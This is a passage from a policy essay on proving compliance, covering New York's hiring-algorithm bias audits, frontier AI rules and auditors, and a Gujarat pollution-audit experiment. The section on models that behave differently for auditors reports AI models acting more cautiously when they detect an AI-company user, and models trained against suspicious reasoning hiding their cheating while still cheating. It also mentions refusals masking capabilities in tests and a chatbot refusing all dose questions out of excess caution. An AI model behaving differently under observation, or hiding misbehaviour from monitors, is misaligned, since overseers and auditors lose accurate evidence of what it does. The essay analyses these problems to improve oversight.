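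A ratio can be low by chance. If the tool selected 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.75, but a difference of three people could easily be luck.

The audit has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the first federal case about bias in a hiring algorithm. Its software had automatically rejected older applicants, which an impact ratio for sex or race would not necessarily have revealed.

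The ratio also does not measure validity, meaning whether the tool selects people who would do the job well. A lottery would have a ratio close to 1 in a large group of applicants but would be useless for hiring. Some audits examined little more than random selection. The rules allow an auditor to use test data when there is too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used applicant scores generated by a random number function.

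For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, who work for a company that performs these audits, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores:

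| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Got an interview | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish the ratio of 1.00, although men were four times as likely to get an interview.

Employers that use the same tool may also combine their data in one audit. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, a ratio of 0.5. If other employers contribute data on 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool selected 3,000 of each, the combined ratio is 0.99, and the first employer can post that figure on its website.

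Applicants often do not state their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors to guess. Some of this data was missing in 83 percent of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 55 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.92, and another 40 applicants did not state their race. If all 40 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 55/140, or 39 percent, and the ratio would be 0.65. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share would be 28 percent.

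### Employers that publish nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The final count was 18 audits, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website might not use hiring software, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software was not covered. It might also be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result, or it might have posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is breaking a rule or is not subject to it.

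The definition of a covered tool is the main cause. An employer needs an audit only if it gives the software's score more weight than any other criterion, so one employer may need an audit while another using identical software does not. Outsiders cannot observe that weight, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's judgement about it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

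The study took place only a few months after enforcement began, and its sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates. But even by November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found published audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day adds up to at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.75 could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits did.

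In Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which looks less favourable than the first study's result. The two results are compatible, because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ratios could have been spread across more than half of the 13 different reports. Some employers clearly publish unflattering numbers, but nobody can work out how biased the city's hiring software is from the results that employers choose to release.

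The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their tools' results and consider whether they need the tools. If an employer drops its software, whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces it, and employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

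### Complaints that went astray

The city relied on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the agency's commissioner, told the city council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. She said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

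Six months later, an audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, revealed another reason for the shortage of complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even a working hotline might have received few calls, because applicants seldom know how much weight an employer gives a score.

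The agency had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the agency agreed to most of the recommendations. According to DLA Piper, the agency promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

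Those demonstrations could help settle which tools the law covers, since an investigator could see how a recruiter uses the score. It is less clear how much has changed in practice. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the agency has more money and staff and enforces the law more aggressively. But the agency handles many kinds of consumer and labour complaints, so a general increase does not establish that hiring software has become a priority. In August 2026, a Washington Legal Foundation briefing (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the important recent development under Local Law 144. The council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

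### Do employers define compliance?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how organisations shape the laws that regulate them. Meyer and Rowan had described organisations that adopt structures because outsiders expect them to. Edelman added that organisations help create those expectations.

In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman applied the theory to American civil rights law. A law bans discrimination but does not specify what an employer must do to comply, so employers create visible structures, such as written policies, diversity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these structures to one another until they seem to be what the law requires. Eventually judges treat a complaint procedure as a sign of a fair employer, without asking whether the procedure works. Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested this idea on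 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to such structures, particularly when ruling on features of an organisation they could not observe directly.

Local Law 144 fits the early stages of this process well. Mayuga called the bias audit "undefined" when the law passed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that even the final rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors and vendors have supplied the pass mark that the law lacks. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias.

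Professionals can also make a vague law stricter, which is consistent with Edelman's theory. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for these audits that cover not only impact ratios but also how a company governs its tool and assesses its risks. These criteria matter only if employers choose to buy audits that use them, and an employer that wants only to satisfy the city can choose a cheaper audit.

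The final stage, in which officials accept the structure as proof of fairness, fits less well. The agency missed 16 of the 17 potential problems, but a lack of expertise and staff explains this more simply than deference does. The Comptroller, another public body, read the same documents and did not defer to them. Employers also seem to expect courts to use a bad audit against them, whereas the complaint procedures in Edelman's cases protected employers. If judges began to accept a good impact ratio as a defence, the theory would fit much better, and employers with good ratios would have a strong reason to publish.

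Employers have had more influence over whom the law covers. An employer can decide that its recruiters do not rely on a score heavily enough for the law to apply, and if nobody challenges that decision, it takes effect without a judge or regulator endorsing it.

### What cryptographic proof would have changed

Better evidence would have prevented some of the faults in the audits. An employer could publish a cryptographic commitment to its applicants' records, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the impact ratios followed from those records, without revealing anyone's race or score. The proof would rule out the arithmetic errors that Gerchick and colleagues found in some audits. Hardware attestation could show that the employer used the same version of the tool that the auditor tested. A signed log would preserve old audits, which some employers replaced with new ones at the same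 web address.

*Pramana* (2026) proposes recording evidence for each candidate as the software runs. The system would attest to each claim it made about a person and to the claim's source, so an auditor would not have to reconstruct the scores from logs. A rejected applicant could use the same record to challenge a mistake. If the system signed each record when the application arrived, an employer would also find it hard to replace real scores with random ones later.

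None of this would establish whether the law covers the tool. If software automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, a signed record could show that. But if a recruiter looks at the score and then reads the application, no chip can measure how much the score affected the decision. A proof also cannot supply the race of an applicant who did not state it, or close the specification gap between an impact ratio and fair hiring. The employer in the earlier example could prove that its ratio is 1.00 and still interview four times as many men as women.

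Cryptographic proof might even make employers less willing to publish audit results. An employer facing a lawsuit can currently argue that the auditor used poor data or made a mistake. Proof would make a ratio of 0.75 harder to dispute, and an employer that feared this could decide that its tool was not covered by the law.

The city could fix its most obvious failures without cryptography. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems by reading documents that companies had already posted. The agency also has to guess what a missing audit means. If every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it did not need one, the agency could investigate false statements.

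A rule for the medicines chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose it required proof of a working filter only from chatbots that "substantially assist" medical decisions, and let each company judge whether its own chatbot did. A company could then describe its chatbot's answers about doses as general information and never produce a proof.

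## Evidence demanded of frontier AI developers in 2026

The main rules for developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, make it fairly clear whom they cover. Two use a threshold of training compute, and the third has a list of signatories. But the developers write much of the standard they have to meet. New York's law, by contrast, prescribed the measure but let employers decide whether the law covered them.

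The first regime is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The second is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The third and newest is an accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
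| Who writes the standard | Each large developer writes its own safety framework | The Act sets broad duties, and developers choose most of the criteria | The companies, which have agreed to develop standards together |
| What counts as evidence | Published frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | Documentation and the Commission's own evaluations | Reports from an internal team and an outside auditor |
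| Who can look behind it | State officials, with help from whistleblowers | The Commission's AI Office | The auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| What happens on failure | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No legal penalty |

### California: each company's own framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets developers set their own thresholds and safeguards.

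The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or for making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law therefore targets policy–practice decoupling, whatever the policy contains. It protects much less against a framework that a company follows but that does not work.

California left these choices open on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early can entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 aims to address this by producing better evidence for later laws. It relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify their claims.

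Verification is the weaker part so far. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so officials rely heavily on companies' documents and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation. Ziosi and co-authors conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. Since working on the study, one author has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports.

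Incident reports are SB 53's closest equivalent to the crash records that researchers used to judge truckers' electronic logs, but AI developers have to notice and report their own incidents. The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so an overdose caused by the medicines chatbot would not qualify.

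### The European Union: strong powers and borrowed definitions

The EU's regulator, the AI Office, has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these powers rest on definitions the Office does not control. In practice, enforcement relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, and developers that sign it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code specifies when during a model's development a developer must disclose information, but largely lets the developer decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Two developers could therefore both comply even if one disclosed far more than the other.

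One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on its model GPT-6 Astra. Testers wanted to know what the model could do if someone tried to misuse it, but the model sometimes refused to try. A refusal could hide an ability or the lack of one. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, tries and fails at 30, and refuses 50:

| Treatment of refusals | Measured success rate |
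|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% |
| Leave them out | 40% |
| Count them as successes | 70% |

If the developer's framework required extra safeguards above 50 percent, only the last method would trigger them. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice because it risks overstating the danger. Another developer could choose differently and call that an ordinary testing method. A cryptographic proof could confirm that any of the three percentages followed from the model's answers, but not which one the regulator should use.

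OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) as the main safeguard. Martino Lena accepts that such decisions may be defensible, but objects that developers do not have to present them as open to challenge.

The argument probably understates what the Office can do. An agency that can run its own evaluations can also decide how to count refusals and doesn't have to accept a developer's definition of success, but it needs staff who understand the models well enough to design those tests. The Office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

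### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's company xAI, signed a safety accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it describes four layers of protection. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

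The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Opinions of it differ. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to a standard for self-regulation but points to unanswered questions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

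In early December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
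| Adopt minimum rules of its own for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check its compliance | End of January 2027 |

Anyone could check whether a company had met most of these deadlines, because they concern whether a team, an auditor or a document exists. None of them concerns how well the controls work, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards to audit. This fits the pattern Meyer and Rowan described, in which organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect. The new teams could still become advocates for safety inside their companies, as some of the specialists hired by banks under the Equator Principles did.

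The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It is harder to judge because it is confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether a review was rigorous without knowing what the reviewers were looking for. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

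Prosecutors investigating a company for something else might still hold it to account for a weak audit. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, independent testing and real-time monitoring of a system's effects. Monitoring effects comes much closer to measuring harm than checking that a company has hired an auditor does. But Edelman found that judges came to accept visible compliance structures as signs of fairness. Prosecutors could make the same mistake if they gave credit for an audit without asking what the auditor had found.

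### Auditors without a standard

The accord does not define who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire an evaluator that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the major risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

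Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from rules favouring accredited assessors. A second auditor, apparently from A-LIGN, made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both have an interest in keeping out cheaper rivals, but their main criticism does not depend on it, since the published commitments do not prevent a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

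Experts have not agreed on what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves, so better definitions would not be enough. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed critics of a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. One was Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they "need access to people, primarily."

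This objection challenges the hope that more verifiable records will make audits better. A signed log can assure an auditor that a million entries are genuine, but an engineer may be able to explain in five minutes which ten matter. However, Chiodo warns that auditors who work beside the engineers and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Auditors may need to work closely with a company to understand it while keeping enough distance to report on it honestly.

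Amodei's plan would let evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a redaction protected a security secret or hid an embarrassing finding.

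The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more broadly that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of an audit requirement too narrow to change much. A companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff miss. But it describes how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and with a poor test even an honest, independent auditor would produce a misleading report.

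Three states have started to regulate AI auditors or their work, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the results. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors. A second California law, AB 1405, creates a register and bars unregistered people or companies from auditing AI. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a commission to study licensing, so the state may consider a bill in early 2027.

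These laws go further than the accord, because an Illinois developer cannot choose to skip the audit and California will control who may perform one. A register keeps out unknown auditors, but a registered auditor can still use a weak test, so much depends on the standards that California's working groups write. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these bills, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts, even though accountants had far more settled standards than AI auditors do.

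### Models that behave differently for auditors

Even an independent auditor with good access may not see a model's usual behaviour. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average.

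Hardware attestation could confirm that an auditor tested the same model the public uses, but that model can still behave differently for auditors than for the public. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary conversations do not help to anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples to measure present harm and deliberate tests to look for harm that has not happened yet.

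Transluce found that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. This is no longer visible in newer models, so auditors have lost a clue. A developer can also remove such clues by penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers who study this kind of monitoring generally advise against such penalties, because the model may learn to stop mentioning a bad action while still taking it.

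Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits it in its reasoning 80 times. After training that penalises such admissions, it cheats on 90 of the 1,000 tasks and admits it 20 times. Someone who read only the reasoning would see 75 percent fewer cases of cheating, although cheating had fallen by 10 percent and the cases the model didn't admit had risen from 20 to 70.

A regulator could cause this problem unintentionally. If a law capped the rate of suspicious statements in a model's reasoning, a developer could comply by training the model to write fewer of them. A signed log would still preserve the reasoning exactly, but the reasoning would be less informative. The regulator would need evidence of what the model did, as well as what it wrote, to detect the change.

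### Rewriting the rule to match the practice

Proof makes it harder for a company to hide a gap between its practice and its rule, but the company can close that gap by either improving the practice or weakening the rule. Suppose the medicines company promises that its filter catches 90 percent of dangerous answers, and an attested test finds that it catches 54 percent. The company could build a better filter, but it could also lower its promise to 50 percent, and the next proof would show full compliance even though the answers were no safer.

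In February 2026, Anthropic openly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, to remove a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without outside help.

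Critics saw a safety company abandoning its most important promise. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, since a pause by one company may only hand the lead to another. But people wanted the commitment for when competition made it hard to stop, and it offers little protection if it lapses whenever rivals press ahead. There is no evidence that better proof of compliance caused Anthropic to drop the commitment, or that the company was about to break it. The case illustrates how companies could avoid having to prove compliance by dropping a commitment, but it doesn't show how often better proof leads them to do so.

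Anthropic's later conduct was mixed. In September Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, and proposed the outside evaluators partly so that others could verify the slowdown. A joint slowdown would not give a rival the lead, but calling for one is a much weaker commitment than promising to stop alone. Days earlier, as Martino Lena points out, Anthropic had not given the British government's AI testers access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Lena allows that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects to relying on good faith for what regulators should do.

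SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that broke a promise to pause in its framework could be fined, but one that removed the promise first would only have to explain why. Critics can use that explanation to put pressure on the company. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a strict one. More reliable evidence would strengthen that incentive by making breaches easier to prove.

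AI changes fast enough that a safeguard chosen in January may be obsolete by June. Developers should be free to replace it with a better one, which a ban on rewriting their rules would prevent. A cryptographic record of every version would show exactly what had changed and when, but someone would still have to judge whether the new rule protected people as well as the old one.

### Broad duties and little cryptographic evidence

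California and the EU now rely mainly on broad duties to assess and reduce risk. The White House accord also has broad aims, although its first deadlines are narrow and easy to check. None of the three requires cryptographic proof or appears to give it special weight. They do not seem to forbid it either, so a developer could include an attestation in the documents it sends to the AI Office.

As of December 2026, the more immediate danger in regulating frontier AI therefore resembles the one Edelman described, in which the regulated companies decide what compliance means. Regulators have not settled on poor rules just because a machine can verify them. That could change when California's working groups and the accord's signatories write detailed standards, because people who have to agree quickly may prefer items that nobody can dispute, such as whether a particular test ran.

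Cryptographic evidence could still strengthen these regimes without narrowing their duties. A developer could prove that it released the same model it tested, which matters when a safety report is supposed to describe the product. An auditor could publish a hash of the full report before the company redacted it. If a court later obtained the full text, it could use the hash to confirm that the text was unaltered, then decide whether the redacted passages were really security secrets.

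## Ways to keep proof tied to its purpose

A hash can prove that nobody altered an auditor's report, but the auditor may have written a lenient report to please the company paying for it. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on how to prevent this.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a system in which highly polluting plants hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

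Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
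- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and engineers visited a sample of them. At those plants, auditors reported 93 percent of readings for suspended particles as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the experiment.

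About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of it was in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

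The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many remained above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases when it exceeded the limit by more than ten times, compared with under 10 percent for plants just above it. A regulator who looked only at the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform had failed.

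Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began. They warn that the engineers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period, as the private operators of China's air monitors seem to have done with city officials. The regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a particular plant.

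An AI regulator could copy much of this. Under the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors. A regulator could instead collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. The main difficulty is that few people can audit a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

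Independent auditors would still miss some deliberate fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on the history of financial auditing to warn that audits have a weak record of detecting it. The paper recommends that regulators either pay for unusually deep access and intensive testing, backed by strong penalties for deception, or state openly that the audit does not cover some kinds of deception.

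### Rules that leave room to learn

Gujarat's auditors could measure the pollution itself. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen proposes three ways to reduce the trade-off between compliance and results in fields where it is harder to know what to measure.

He advises rule-makers to consider the whole system before they settle on a rule, by mapping who it affects and simulating its indirect effects. In a simulation for the medicines chatbot, a filter that blocks every mention of a large dose might send worried parents to an internet forum with worse advice. This takes little effort compared with enforcing a bad rule for years. But a simulation is only as good as its assumptions, which are least reliable in opaque fields.

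Another remedy is to get adopters to share the rule's goal. Wijen recommends selecting adopters carefully, training them regularly, and forming groups in which they learn from one another, such as the farmers' clubs that some sustainability standards use. People who share the goal need fewer detailed rules and may find better methods than the rule-maker did. Wijen accepts that expecting purely self-interested adopters to adopt the goal would be naïve. An AI regulator also cannot restrict a law to companies that agree with it.

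Companies can explain a rule's purpose to their staff. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop where practitioners rated 14 strategies for meeting regulatory requirements. They generally thought that telling users about the AI and having people oversee it would achieve a lot for little effort, while technical documentation, data governance and risk management would achieve little for a lot of effort. The paper concludes that staff engage better with a requirement when they understand why it matters. The ratings are opinions, not measurements of impact, but they suggest that engineers may treat evidence produced mainly for outsiders as box-ticking. Showing them the overdose that led to the rule would take little effort and make its purpose clear.

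Wijen also suggests combining a few universal principles with separate standards for particular niches. A small fishery with little data on its fish, for example, needs a different standard from a large one. All companies that offer health chatbots could likewise have to count harmful answers, with separate tests for advice on children's doses and on dangerous drug combinations. Companies may place themselves in the niche with the easiest standard, much as employers in New York decided that the hiring law did not cover them, so someone other than the company should decide which standard applies.

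Companies can also do a lot to make their own policies work. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compared the social and environmental programmes of four multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The companies, identified by pseudonyms, reported similar outside pressures but had very different results. At SouthMining and WaterCo, five of the seven programmes the researchers could judge achieved their goals, compared with one of six at NorthMining and TobaCo.

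The two more successful companies took what the researchers call an experimental approach, in which local managers learned about conditions around each site and adjusted the programme to fit. SouthMining, for example, consulted local communities about its HIV programme and responded to their concerns. NorthMining and TobaCo gathered information centrally and aimed for consistent practices everywhere, and their managers mostly described the programmes as protection against risk. Some managers at the more successful companies were confident that such work would eventually pay, which left them freer to experiment.

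One NorthMining programme failed badly despite full compliance. The head of the company's legal department told the researchers, "We obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes." The company had formed a partnership with local authorities, meant to benefit people near a mine, but the authorities were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Cryptographic proof of every payment would not have helped the residents. They occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died.

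Four companies are too few to establish that experimentation caused the better results. The researchers also judged success by the views of managers and intended beneficiaries rather than measuring it directly. But their explanation fits even the two programmes that failed at the more successful companies, because those programmes lacked the detailed local knowledge found in the others.

The finding complicates a regime based on proof because, as Athanasopoulou and colleagues point out, outsiders can judge whether a company is consistent much more easily than whether it experiments well. Attestation makes consistency even easier to judge, since it can prove that the same program ran at every site. The researchers recommend that outside evaluators also examine how a company learns from its results and adapts. A regulator could ask the chatbot company for the last five changes to its filter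 and the harmful answers that prompted each one. A signed log could show that the company recorded those answers before changing the filter.

### Duties and tests beyond the proof

A law could treat the chatbot company's valid proof as evidence of care after an overdose, but not as a complete defence. The company would still be responsible if it knew, or should have known, that its answers were hurting people.

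Such a duty gives the company a reason to make efforts that it cannot prove. In the earlier model of provable and unprovable effort, with *k* = 0.5, raising the reward for proof to 1.6 reduced safety to 2.27. If the duty also raised the reward for unprovable effort, γ, from 1 to 1.5, safety would be

(1.6 − 0.5 × 1.5)/0.75 + 3 × (1.5 − 0.5 × 1.6)/0.75 ≈ 3.93.

This benefit depends on somebody measuring the harm, as road tests did for diesel cars. The duty could also make the company so cautious that the chatbot refuses every question about doses, including those from parents who have nobody else to ask. Requiring the company to look for harm and correct what it finds would carry less of this risk than automatic liability for every bad answer, but would also give injured families less protection.

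Unannounced tests outside the proved policy would address displacement and the habit of designing for a known test. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements, so they could catch a false reading but not a pollutant the regulator had forgotten to include. Testers of the chatbot should therefore ask about things its filter does not check, such as whether a dose suits a child's weight. They should pose as ordinary customers and vary their wording.

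A pharmacist would need about 67 hours to grade 2,000 answers at two minutes each, and a regulator could afford to pay for that time. Fairness is a harder problem, because the company may have followed every rule it knew about. The regulator could respond to a bad result by ordering a correction or revising the rule, and fine only companies that ignore the warning.

### Stating limits and retiring rules

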